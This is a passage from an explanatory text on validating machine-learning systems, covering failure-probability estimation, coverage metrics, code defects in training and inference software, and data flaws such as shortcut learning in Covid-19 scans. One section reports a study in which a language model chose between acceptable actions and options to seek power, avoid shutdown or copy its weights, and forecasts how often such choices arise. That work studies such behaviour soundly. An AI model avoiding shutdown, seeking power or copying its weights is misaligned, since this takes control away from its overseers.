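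The engineer in the example already knew where the detector was weak. Suppose the detector also fails in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary cases, so the true failure rate is about 1 in 3,300. The 2,500 ordinary runs have a 78 percent chance of containing none of these failures. If they contain none, the estimate would remain near 1 in 5,000, and its apparent error would still be only 4 percent.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that allows for this. They draw a share α of the runs from the suspect region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most

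*P̂* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1)(1 − α)),

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results. The last term covers heavily weighted failures that the sample may have missed.

For the dusk-rain test, with α = 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, the three terms are about 0.0002, 0.00002 and 0.0034, which gives a bound of about 1 in 270, far above the estimate. Random sampling with one failure in 5,000 runs would give a tighter bound, about 1 in 1,050. But the last term of the weighted bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, while the uncertainty in random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the weighted bound becomes tighter after roughly half a million runs. Dietrich and colleagues observed both rates in a simulated test of adaptive cruise control. For the pedestrian detector, 5,000 runs are enough for a good estimate but not for a strong guarantee.

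### What a found failure establishes

Suppose the specification requires the detector to find every pedestrian within 40 metres in any rain. If the specification covers dusk, a single miss in those conditions at dusk means the detector fails verification, however rare rain at dusk is. The car maker's requirements cover "daytime" driving, so somebody would have to decide whether dusk counts. If the detector only had to find 99 pedestrians in 100, one miss wouldn't violate the requirement.

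For validation, the engineer also needs to know whether the case could happen on a real road and how often. The weighted rate of 1 in 5,000 helps the car maker decide whether the car is ready to sell. If its cars meet 100,000 pedestrians a day, they will fail to detect about 20. But the average doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread. Someone walking home in the rain at dusk has a one-in-five chance of going undetected at each encounter. The 500 raw failures show this concentration, and developers can use them to fix the system.

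### A runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on a real network in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. The network finds the runway in pictures from a camera on an aircraft about to land, and a failure is a missed runway. A flight simulator generated each picture from two numbers, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. Moss and colleagues assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees, and they gave more weight to short distances, where a detection matters more.

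Their program fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at each combination of angle and distance. In every round it tested the network at three new points: one where the model's prediction was most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. After 333 rounds it had found 571 failures in 999 pictures, while random sampling would have found about 6. After weighting, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058.

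Unlike the dusk-rain estimate, this figure comes from the fitted model, which the program evaluated on a fine grid of angles and distances. The figure could therefore miss a small group of failures between the tested points. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values, but those problems had only two inputs each, and the true rate for the runway detector is unknown. Including weather, time of day and different airports would add more inputs, and Gaussian processes, the type of statistical model used here, become harder to fit as the number of inputs grows.

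### Combining search with proof

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, places search and formal methods in one framework. An engineer first describes the system and the property to be checked in a common form. The book covers falsification and failure-probability estimation, then formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach.

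The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), based on the book, applies the sequence to two aircraft on a collision course. A controller is meant to keep them apart, but its observations may contain errors. The engineer states the property, searches for errors that cause a collision, estimates how likely a collision is, and then computes the reachable set, assuming the errors stay within fixed limits.

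If the reachable set contains no collision, no errors within those limits can cause one. But such sets are often larger than the true range of outcomes, for the same reason that interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. When the set includes a collision, a search can look for a real one in that area. Finding one confirms that the errors can cause a collision, but if the search finds none, the engineer needs a tighter calculation or more runs.

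### Measures of coverage

The value of a search that finds no failure depends on how thoroughly it covered the test space. Corso and colleagues describe two geometric measures of this coverage. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test point, so a large value means a large untested gap. Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between any region's share of the space and its share of the tests. For example, the difference is 0.5 for a region with 20 percent of the space and 70 percent of the tests.

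Some combinations may be impossible to reach, which would make full coverage impossible. Engineers can instead stop testing when extra tests hardly increase coverage. Coverage measures include only the dimensions that someone chose, so tests that evenly cover every distance and walking speed may include no rain.

Other researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network. Testers of conventional software count the lines of code that their tests execute, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as the equivalent for networks, defined as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. A few pictures run most of a network's code, but 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits activated only 57.7 to 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. Neuron coverage therefore looked like a much more demanding standard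 than line coverage.

Later results weakened the case for neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 percent coverage, and reports that unusual inputs could still cause errors after coverage was complete. The measure depends heavily on the network and on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active. Finer versions divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between the two. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared models retrained on two types of generated examples and found no significant difference in quality, which added to the doubts about coverage as a guide. Researchers still propose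 new criteria, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of one of them.

The comparison between neurons and lines of code is weak because each neuron contributes to many different outputs. Twenty-five pictures taken in dry weather might activate every neuron in the pedestrian detector without showing how the detector responds to an umbrella. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set is thorough.

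### Finding weak subgroups

A long list of failures is more useful if developers can see what the failures have in common. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) presents a tool that groups test inputs automatically. It compresses each input into a short list of numbers and clusters inputs whose lists are similar. There are many ways to do both steps, so the tool favors groupings whose clusters a separately trained network can tell apart. Developers can then look for clusters with high failure rates or with too few examples.

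To test the tool, De Vita and colleagues planted artificial faults in models and checked whether inputs from selected clusters exposed them. Inputs from the selected clusters, 9 percent of the total, exposed a fault every time, while the same number of random inputs did so 65 percent of the time. Planting faults let the researchers check the results against known faults, but real faults may be less concentrated.

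Comparing many groups will also turn up some that look weak by chance. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of people everywhere, and a tool divides 5,000 test cases into 50 groups of 100. There is about a 60 percent chance that at least one group will contain four or more misses. Developers should therefore collect new cases of the suspected type before they conclude that the weakness is real. In the earlier example, the 40 misses among 100 people with umbrellas are far too many to be due to chance.

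### Language models and forecasts from small samples

Rare failures are especially important in language models because a test may contain a thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, this probability may be one in a hundred for some prompts and one in a million for others. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and extrapolate from the ten highest.

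Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The method assumes that −ln *Q*(*n*) falls by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, as statistical theory predicts for the extremes of many distributions. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 0.001 and one in 1,000 reaches 0.01. The values of −ln *Q* are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then about 0.05 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.13 for one in 100,000.

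Jones and colleagues first applied this to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 34 percent of them were too low. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the probabilities rather than only the highest ones, underestimated the true value 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

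A second experiment tested behaviour under ordinary instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. The prompts assigned the model different personalities and jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. Claude also wrote multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable action and one in which the model would seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its weights or important information elsewhere. It then answered the questions under the different system prompts.

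The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The gap was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of system prompts would lead the model to a bad choice. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method.

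Even an estimate that is off by a factor of 11 can distinguish a behaviour that will appear every day from one that may never appear. The design has other limits. One model wrote the prompts and questions and also answered them, so the test may omit instructions that real developers would write. The model may also behave differently when it can act freely than when it chooses between two printed options. The method also relies on prompts in use resembling those in the test, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

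### Misleading test cases

A program rewarded for causing failures may produce cases that are impossible, such as a pedestrian moving 5 metres between two frames, or cases where no driver could stop in time, such as somebody stepping out one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. An impossible case should have zero weight in a probability estimate, but only if the engineer's model of the environment assigns it zero probability. Corso and colleagues describe searches that penalise disturbances for breaking set rules, such as a requirement that other drivers obey traffic laws. Jones and colleagues raise a similar objection to optimising prompts for language models, because the resulting prompts may be too rare to occur in practice.

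*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a generative model to produce errors in a car's observations. It scores the generator by the share of simulations that end in a collision, how well the failures match the common types, and how much of the full variety of failures they include. A generator that repeated one realistic crash would have a high collision rate but include little of that variety.

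The simulator may also be wrong. When the organisers of a 2021 contest between falsification tools independently rechecked the failures the tools had found, they discovered configuration errors and computational discrepancies (*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, 2021). For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the network's answers with those it gave in simulation.

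Errors in the simulator or in the assumed conditions carry over into the estimate. If the detector fails in 20 percent of simulated dusk rain but only 5 percent of real dusk rain, the estimate of 1 in 5,000 is four times the true rate. If dusk rain makes up 0.3 percent of driving rather than 0.1 percent, the estimate is a third of the true rate. The engineer needs pictures of real rain to correct the first error and weather records to correct the second, since more simulation runs will correct neither.

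After developers retrain a detector on cases it failed, they need new cases to measure its failure rate. Suppose they add the 500 failed cases to the training data, and the retrained detector passes all 500, perhaps because it has learned those particular scenes. They then run 2,500 new cases in dusk rain, and it fails 250. Retraining has cut the failure rate in dusk rain from 20 to 10 percent, but a developer who tested only the old cases would have thought the problem was gone. Developers should still keep the old cases to check that those failures have not returned. They also need to search outside dusk rain again, because retraining changes the weights that the detector uses in every kind of weather.

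## Code defects

A code defect makes a program compute something other than what its developers intended. The program may prepare the data, train the model, run the trained model or act on its answers. Engineers can verify the program against the developers' intention even when nobody can specify what the model should answer. For example, when a program shuffles the training data, every developer intends each picture to keep its own label.

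A bad decision is not a code defect if the program carries it out correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, worse in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, and later told the model to write shorter answers. Users disliked the lower default, and the instruction reduced scores on one evaluation by 3 percent. Anthropic reversed both changes, but neither was a code defect, because the software did what the engineers intended. The other change contained a code defect, because it deleted far more of the model's earlier reasoning than they intended.

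### Where code defects occur

Programs that prepare data usually keep the pictures and the labels in separate lists. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) describes a common bug in which the shuffling step puts the two lists in different orders. The network then learns from wrong labels, although the labellers made no mistakes. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a loading program that kept loading identical prompts instead of working through the set. The paper studies 308 bugs in software that spreads the work of large models over many processors. Developers had fixed 48 percent of them by changing ten lines of code or fewer.

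In the training code, a developer may copy the lines that create a layer and forget to change the copy's input, which leaves one layer disconnected from the network. Another mistake is to add along the wrong direction of a table when computing the loss, the gap between the network's answers and the labels that training reduces. For a batch of 32 pictures, the table has one row per picture and one column per class. The program should combine the numbers within each row, because adding down the columns mixes information from unrelated pictures.

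An inference engine is a program that runs a trained language model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, describe a bug in vLLM, a popular engine. An error in vLLM's code for encoding the positions of words caused a model to produce different text than it did in its original software.

The defect in Claude Code was in the application around the model. The application normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the application cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The defect passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause because the defect affected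 only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

### Why training hides them

Training lowers the loss of whatever the program actually computes, so the weights often adapt to a defect. Suppose the pedestrian detector's software reverses the colours both in training and in the car. The network learns to recognise people in reversed colours and may work as well as one trained on correct colours. The defect does harm only if the software reverses the colours in one setting and not the other. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) quotes a developer whose program loaded data with the channels in the wrong position: "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

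Other defects make learning worse without stopping it. A classifier typically uses softmax to produce its probabilities, and the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Some library functions apply softmax before computing the loss. Ben Braiek and Khomh found several developers who had already applied it before calling such a function, so it was applied twice.

With two classes, a perfect answer of (1, 0) then becomes (0.73, 0.27), because e/(e + 1) is 0.73. The loss can therefore never fall below −ln 0.73, or 0.31. But raising the correct class's score still reduces the loss, so the network learns and may classify most pictures correctly. The loss falls and then levels off, much as it would with a hard problem or poor data.

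Accuracy is a poor way to detect code defects for the same reason. If a detector finds 96 percent of pedestrians, nobody knows whether a correct program would have found 98 percent.

### Catalogues of real faults

Humbatova and colleagues compiled an early catalogue of these problems. They read 1,059 items from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where developers share code. They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners and surveyed another 21 to check the result. The catalogue contains 92 types of fault under five headings: the model, its inputs and tensors (arrays of numbers), training, graphics processors, and calls to library functions.

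The written sources and the interviews differed greatly in the faults they reported. The most common fault in the written sources was a tensor of the wrong shape, which usually produces an error message that a developer can post online. A lack of training data came up 14 times in the interviews but never in the written sources. In the survey, 71 percent of developers said a wrong tensor shape took little effort to fix, while 78 percent said problems with training data took a lot.

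The three-way scheme treats missing data and wrong labels as data deficiencies, but this catalogue counts them as faults alongside programming mistakes. The catalogue also leaves out general programming errors, such as a loop that stops too early, because they are not specific to deep learning. The three-way scheme would class such a loop as a code defect if it skipped the last thousand training pictures. The figure of 92 is therefore not a count of types of code defect.

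Researchers also collect real faults to test debugging tools, but many of these collections no longer match their sources. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined five collections containing 490 faults, of which 305 were suitable for analysis. They checked whether the faulty code, the repair and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4 percent) met all four conditions.

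One developer's digit classifier was only 10 percent accurate. The accepted answer on Stack Overflow explained that the program rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, probably because of a typing mistake. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95 percent. The version in the collection also changed two activation functions and the batch size, so a tool could be credited with finding faults that were not in the developer's program.

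Jahangirova and colleagues then dropped the conditions on training data for faults that concern only tensor shapes, and reproduced 49 of the 90 faults they tried. A debugging tool's score on these collections is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a working project.

### Inference engines and agents

Many developers now build on language models that someone else trained, so more of their code defects occur in inference and applications. Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs from five inference engines. Some bugs had more than one cause or symptom.

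| Cause | Share of causes | Crashes | Unexpected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality, such as a wrongly coded algorithm | 41% | 245 | 88 |
| Environment, such as incompatible hardware or library versions | 29% | 237 | 15 |
| Configuration | 23% | 153 | 26 |
| Handling of input and output | 4% | 16 | 13 |
| Memory and other resources | 4% | 22 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues found that 65 percent of the engine bugs they studied caused a crash, 13 percent caused unexpected output, and about 1 percent were silent errors. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that the vast majority of bugs in training programs fail silently. Part of the difference may be that engines have fewer silent errors, because they have no learning step that could adapt to a defect. But Liu and colleagues could count only bugs that somebody had noticed, reported and resolved. Users easily notice a crash but may blame a wrong answer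 on the model rather than the engine, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher.

The wrong outputs that users reported were conspicuous. The 102 bugs that affected the generated text produced garbled characters (37), incoherent text (20), different answers across settings even with all randomness switched off (17), abnormal length (15) or repetition (13). Testers can check for all five symptoms without knowing the right answer, but an engine bug that makes a model slightly worse at arithmetic might cause none of them.

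*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) studies bugs in agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. It labels 1,268 posts and pieces of code by the bug's type, cause and effect.

| Label | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Type: logic, such as a missing step or condition | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Type: libraries and their interfaces | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Type: configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% |
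| Cause: steps or conditions coded wrongly | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| Cause: unmet requirements, such as conflicting versions | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Effect: crash | 60.6% | 47.0% |
| Effect: incorrect output | 16.6% | 14.9% |

The most common problems also occur in conventional software. Islam and colleagues include some problems that are not code defects, such as an outage at the company that runs the model. Parsing bugs, which occur when the model's answer is not in the format the program expects, made up only 3.6 percent of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 0.5 percent on GitHub.

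### Repairing planted bugs

Because the true number of silent defects in real projects is unknown, some researchers plant bugs and measure how many a debugger finds. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) did this to test AI agents. They built working programs for 22 machine-learning competitions and had an AI agent insert bugs anywhere from data loading to evaluation. Programs at the easier levels have 1, 5 or 10 bugs each. Those at the hardest level are about twice as long and have 23 to 60. Automated runs checked that the inserted changes reduced performance or caused a crash.

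Another agent then had to repair the program without seeing the original. A repair counted as full if it brought the score back to at least 99 percent of the original, the program still ran the parts that had contained bugs, and a language model confirmed that the agent had properly fixed every bug. Across 14 models, the best rate of full repair was 95 percent with one bug, 32 percent with five, 32 percent with ten and 9 percent at the hardest level.

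Some of this decline follows from the number of bugs alone. An agent that fixed each bug with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, would fix all of them in 77 percent of programs with five bugs, 60 percent with ten and 8 percent with fifty. The result for the hardest level is close to this calculation, but the results for five and ten bugs are far below it, so the agents must also have found these bugs harder to fix.

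A program's score can recover while bugs remain. When programs contained ten bugs, those repaired by Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92 percent of their original score on average, but the model fully repaired only 3 of the 22 programs. A developer who stops when the score looks normal will leave such bugs behind.

Wu and colleagues call a bug silent if it leaves the validation score intact and spoils only the predictions on the test data. All the models they examined bug by bug fixed silent bugs less often than visible ones. In one program, an off-by-one label index left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017. The agent could see only the validation score, which did not reveal the bug.

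An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real projects. The most realistic bugs were also the hardest to fix, and were typically poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples. These count as defects in the experiment because the original program defines the intended behaviour. An agent that has never seen the original may be unable to tell such a bug from a deliberate choice.

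### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of code defects in a product with millions of users. The company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three defects overlapped, and each made some of Claude's answers worse.

The earliest defect was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some short requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users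 had a much worse experience than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic engineers introduced a faulty configuration on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The defect affected three models, and Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

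The remaining defect had a longer history. After a language model gives each possible next token a probability, the software picks one of the most probable. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. For example, 0.4004 and 0.4010 round to the same number in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit format. The engineers added a workaround.

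In late August 2025, they released code that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have made mistakes only among the least probable of them, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

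Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that engineers opened an investigation, which uncovered all three defects. Anthropic says that examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses helped to isolate them. Engineers first observed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. After users reported what appeared to be the same problem in Claude Opus 3, engineers reversed the change there on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

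Anthropic says its evaluations missed the defects partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, such as a bad token, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. For example, suppose an evaluation has 500 single-request tasks, of which the model normally solves 80 percent. If 0.8 percent of the requests go to the wrong servers and all of those fail, the expected score drops by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the 1.8-point standard deviation due to chance alone.

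Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the failures harder to reproduce. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the live system to catch routing errors. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

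### Checks for training and inference code

A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input with a known answer. To test the shuffling step, a developer can make pictures of the numbers 1 to 100, label each with its number, and check that the pictures and labels still match after shuffling. To test the loss, the developer can change one picture in a batch and check that the losses for the other pictures stay the same. If the program adds up columns instead of rows, those losses will change.

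Another quick check is to train the network on a single small batch, perhaps ten pictures, until it has memorised them. A network with millions of weights should bring the loss close to zero. If the code applies softmax twice in a two-class problem, the loss will stop at about 0.31 instead. The check can miss defects, because a network can memorise ten wrong labels as easily as ten right ones, and it may still memorise the batch when a layer is disconnected.

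A gradient check tests the slopes that training uses to adjust the weights. For a single weight *w* and a small number ε, the slope of the loss *L* should be close to

(*L*(*w* + ε) − *L*(*w* − ε))/(2ε).

If *L*(*w*) = *w*³ and *w* = 2, the true slope is 12, and the formula gives 12.0001 with ε = 0.01. A developer who had mistakenly coded the slope as 3*w* would get 6 and see the error. Modern libraries derive most slopes automatically, so this check is mainly useful for slopes coded by hand. It cannot detect a wrong loss function, because the code may still compute that function's slope correctly.

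Programs can also check for warning signs during training. *DeepDiagnosis*, a tool by Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2022), looks for eight, including a loss that stops falling and a layer in which more than 70 percent of the ReLUs output zero. In one example, a developer had applied softmax to a network with a single output. Softmax divides the exponential of each input by the sum of all the exponentials, so with only one output the result is always 1. The tool identified the faulty activation function in 35 seconds.

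The most direct way to check inference code is to run the same weights and inputs through two implementations, such as a fast engine and a slow but simple reference program, and compare the outputs. This could have exposed vLLM's error in encoding word positions. Anthropic's engineers demonstrated the compiler bug with a similar comparison, running a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors.

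Rounding normally causes small differences, so testers should compare the probabilities within a set tolerance rather than require identical text. They also need to vary the batch size and other settings, since the compiler bug appeared only in some configurations. Even then, two implementations can agree because they share a defect. If the car's chip and the training computer both receive pictures from the same faulty resizing program, their rectangles will match despite the defect.

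## Data deficiencies

A data deficiency is a fault in the training data. To test for one, developers improve the data and retrain the model without changing the code or the training method. If the failure disappears, the data were deficient. For the pedestrian detector, they would draw the missing rectangles around people under umbrellas, retrain the network, and count how many of those people it still misses. Training starts from random weights, so results vary between runs. Developers should therefore retrain several times on both the old and the new data to check that any improvement isn't due to chance.

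A failure can pass this test even if changes other than better data would also have helped. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer whose image classifier performed badly. It had 15 classes and only 15 training pictures of each. Another programmer suggested collecting more pictures and adding layers to the network, and either change might have raised the accuracy.

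Data can be deficient in several ways.

| Problem | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Labellers drew no rectangle around people under umbrellas |
| Missing or rare cases | Only 20 of the 80,000 training pictures show snow |
| Misleading correlation | Almost every pedestrian in the pictures is on a zebra crossing, so the network relies on the stripes |
| Leakage | Two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart end up in the training set and the test set |
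| Distribution shift | The car maker moves the camera from the windscreen to the bumper |
| Poisoning | An intruder adds pictures in which nobody carrying a red bag has a rectangle |

Leakage may not make the model worse, but it inflates the test score, which hides other faults. Distribution shift can appear years after training, even if the data haven't changed. If the specification covers the new conditions, the training data are deficient; otherwise, the product is in use outside its operational domain.

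### The children in the Covid-19 scans

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to recognise the disease in chest scans. They had few scans of infected patients, most of them adults, and often took their uninfected controls from older public collections. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on such models and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen papers had used a collection of scans from children aged one to five as controls, often without mentioning the patients' age.

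Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023) found this problem in their own work, which they describe in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. They trained a network on a random half of a popular public database of chest X-rays, which held 219 scans from patients with Covid-19, 1,345 from patients with other viral pneumonia and 1,341 normal scans. The network classified 91 percent of the test scans correctly.

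They then made heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer. One showed the network relying on the letter R, which marks the patient's right side on some X-rays. To stop this, they had people outline the throat, lungs and torso on nearly 3,000 scans, and changed the training to penalise reliance on anything outside the outlines. Accuracy rose to 94.5 percent.

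The doctors on the team noticed that the new heatmaps highlighted areas around the shoulder, where children's bones are still developing. The team checked the sources of the scans and found that every normal scan and every scan of other viral pneumonia showed a child, while the Covid-19 patients were mainly older adults. Removing one misleading cue had raised the score but left a more serious one, the patients' age, in place.

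Age alone could not have produced the whole score, because it does not distinguish healthy children from children with pneumonia. Pfeuffer and colleagues trained a network on only those two groups, and it was 94 percent accurate. The network had presumably learned something about pneumonia, but the database did not identify patients, so scans of the same child may have been in both the training and test sets.

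Accuracy fell to 67 percent when the children's scans were replaced with 1,106 scans from another database. This drop does not measure the effect of age precisely, because the new collection was less than half the size of the old one and the test scans were also different.

### Why held-out scans did not reveal the problem

In a hypothetical collection of scans, 95 percent of the infected patients are adults and all the healthy patients are children. A model that labels every adult "Covid-19" and every child "healthy" would correctly classify 95 percent of the infected patients and all the healthy ones in held-out scans from that collection. At an adult clinic where one patient in ten has Covid-19, it would label everyone as infected and be right 10 percent of the time.

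The held-out scans come from the same collection as the training scans, so age and illness are correlated in both. Holding out ten times as many scans would only give a more precise estimate of the model's performance on that collection, not on scans from elsewhere. Of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

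Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, measured how misleading such tests could be. They trained three published types of model on COVIDx, a widely used public collection, to distinguish Covid-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia, then tested the models on scans from other public collections and from hospitals in Leeds.

| Model | Accuracy on COVIDx | Other public collections | Leeds hospitals |
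|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

Of the 1,369 Leeds scans, 611 came from patients with Covid-19. A program that labelled every scan "Covid-19" would have scored 45 percent, as high as the best of the three models.

Such a gap could also come from the network, for example if it were flexible enough to learn irrelevant details. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this explanation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their main network lost half its predictive performance on outside data, and simpler models trained on the same scans did not have a smaller gap. They also swapped the side markers between scans of infected and uninfected patients. A marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping the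 markers provides stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows the effect of changing the cue.

Testing on outside data does not expose every misleading correlation. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women were infected at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a clue and do well on both tests.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports that models still used cues specific to each data source after researchers had removed the age difference and cropped the scans to the lungs. The paper also notes that radiologists do not routinely or accurately diagnose Covid-19 from X-rays alone. Better data would stop a model from treating adulthood as a sign of infection, but nobody knew how accurate a detector trained on ideal data could be.

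### Leakage

Roberts and colleagues also found "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other datasets and released under new names. The makers of one dataset had combined several collections without realising that one collection already contained another. A developer who trains a model on one such dataset and tests it on another may test the model on scans it was trained on. One reviewed paper did this while claiming to have tested on outside data.

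Suppose a fifth of the test scans are copies of training scans, and a model gets all of the copies right but only 70 percent of the others. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76 percent, and the excess comes from memory. Exact copies are easy to find, but two scans of one patient are not copies and can still leak information. Developers should therefore assign whole patients, rather than single scans, to the training or test set. For the pedestrian detector, they should assign whole drives. (Language models that had seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training are another case of leakage.)

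### Wrong labels in test sets

A wrong test label is a fault in the measurement rather than in the training data, because correcting it does not change the model. But training and test labels often come from the same process, and developers rely on test scores to find their models' weaknesses.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every class. A program flagged examples whose given label seemed much less likely than another class. The researchers selected some of the flagged examples for review, and five online workers judged each one. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the suspected errors.

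The label error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent, ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, 2,916 of 50,000 labels (about 6 percent) were wrong. Experts later examined a sample of ImageNet pictures that the program had not flagged and found errors in 16 percent of them, which suggests that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20 percent.

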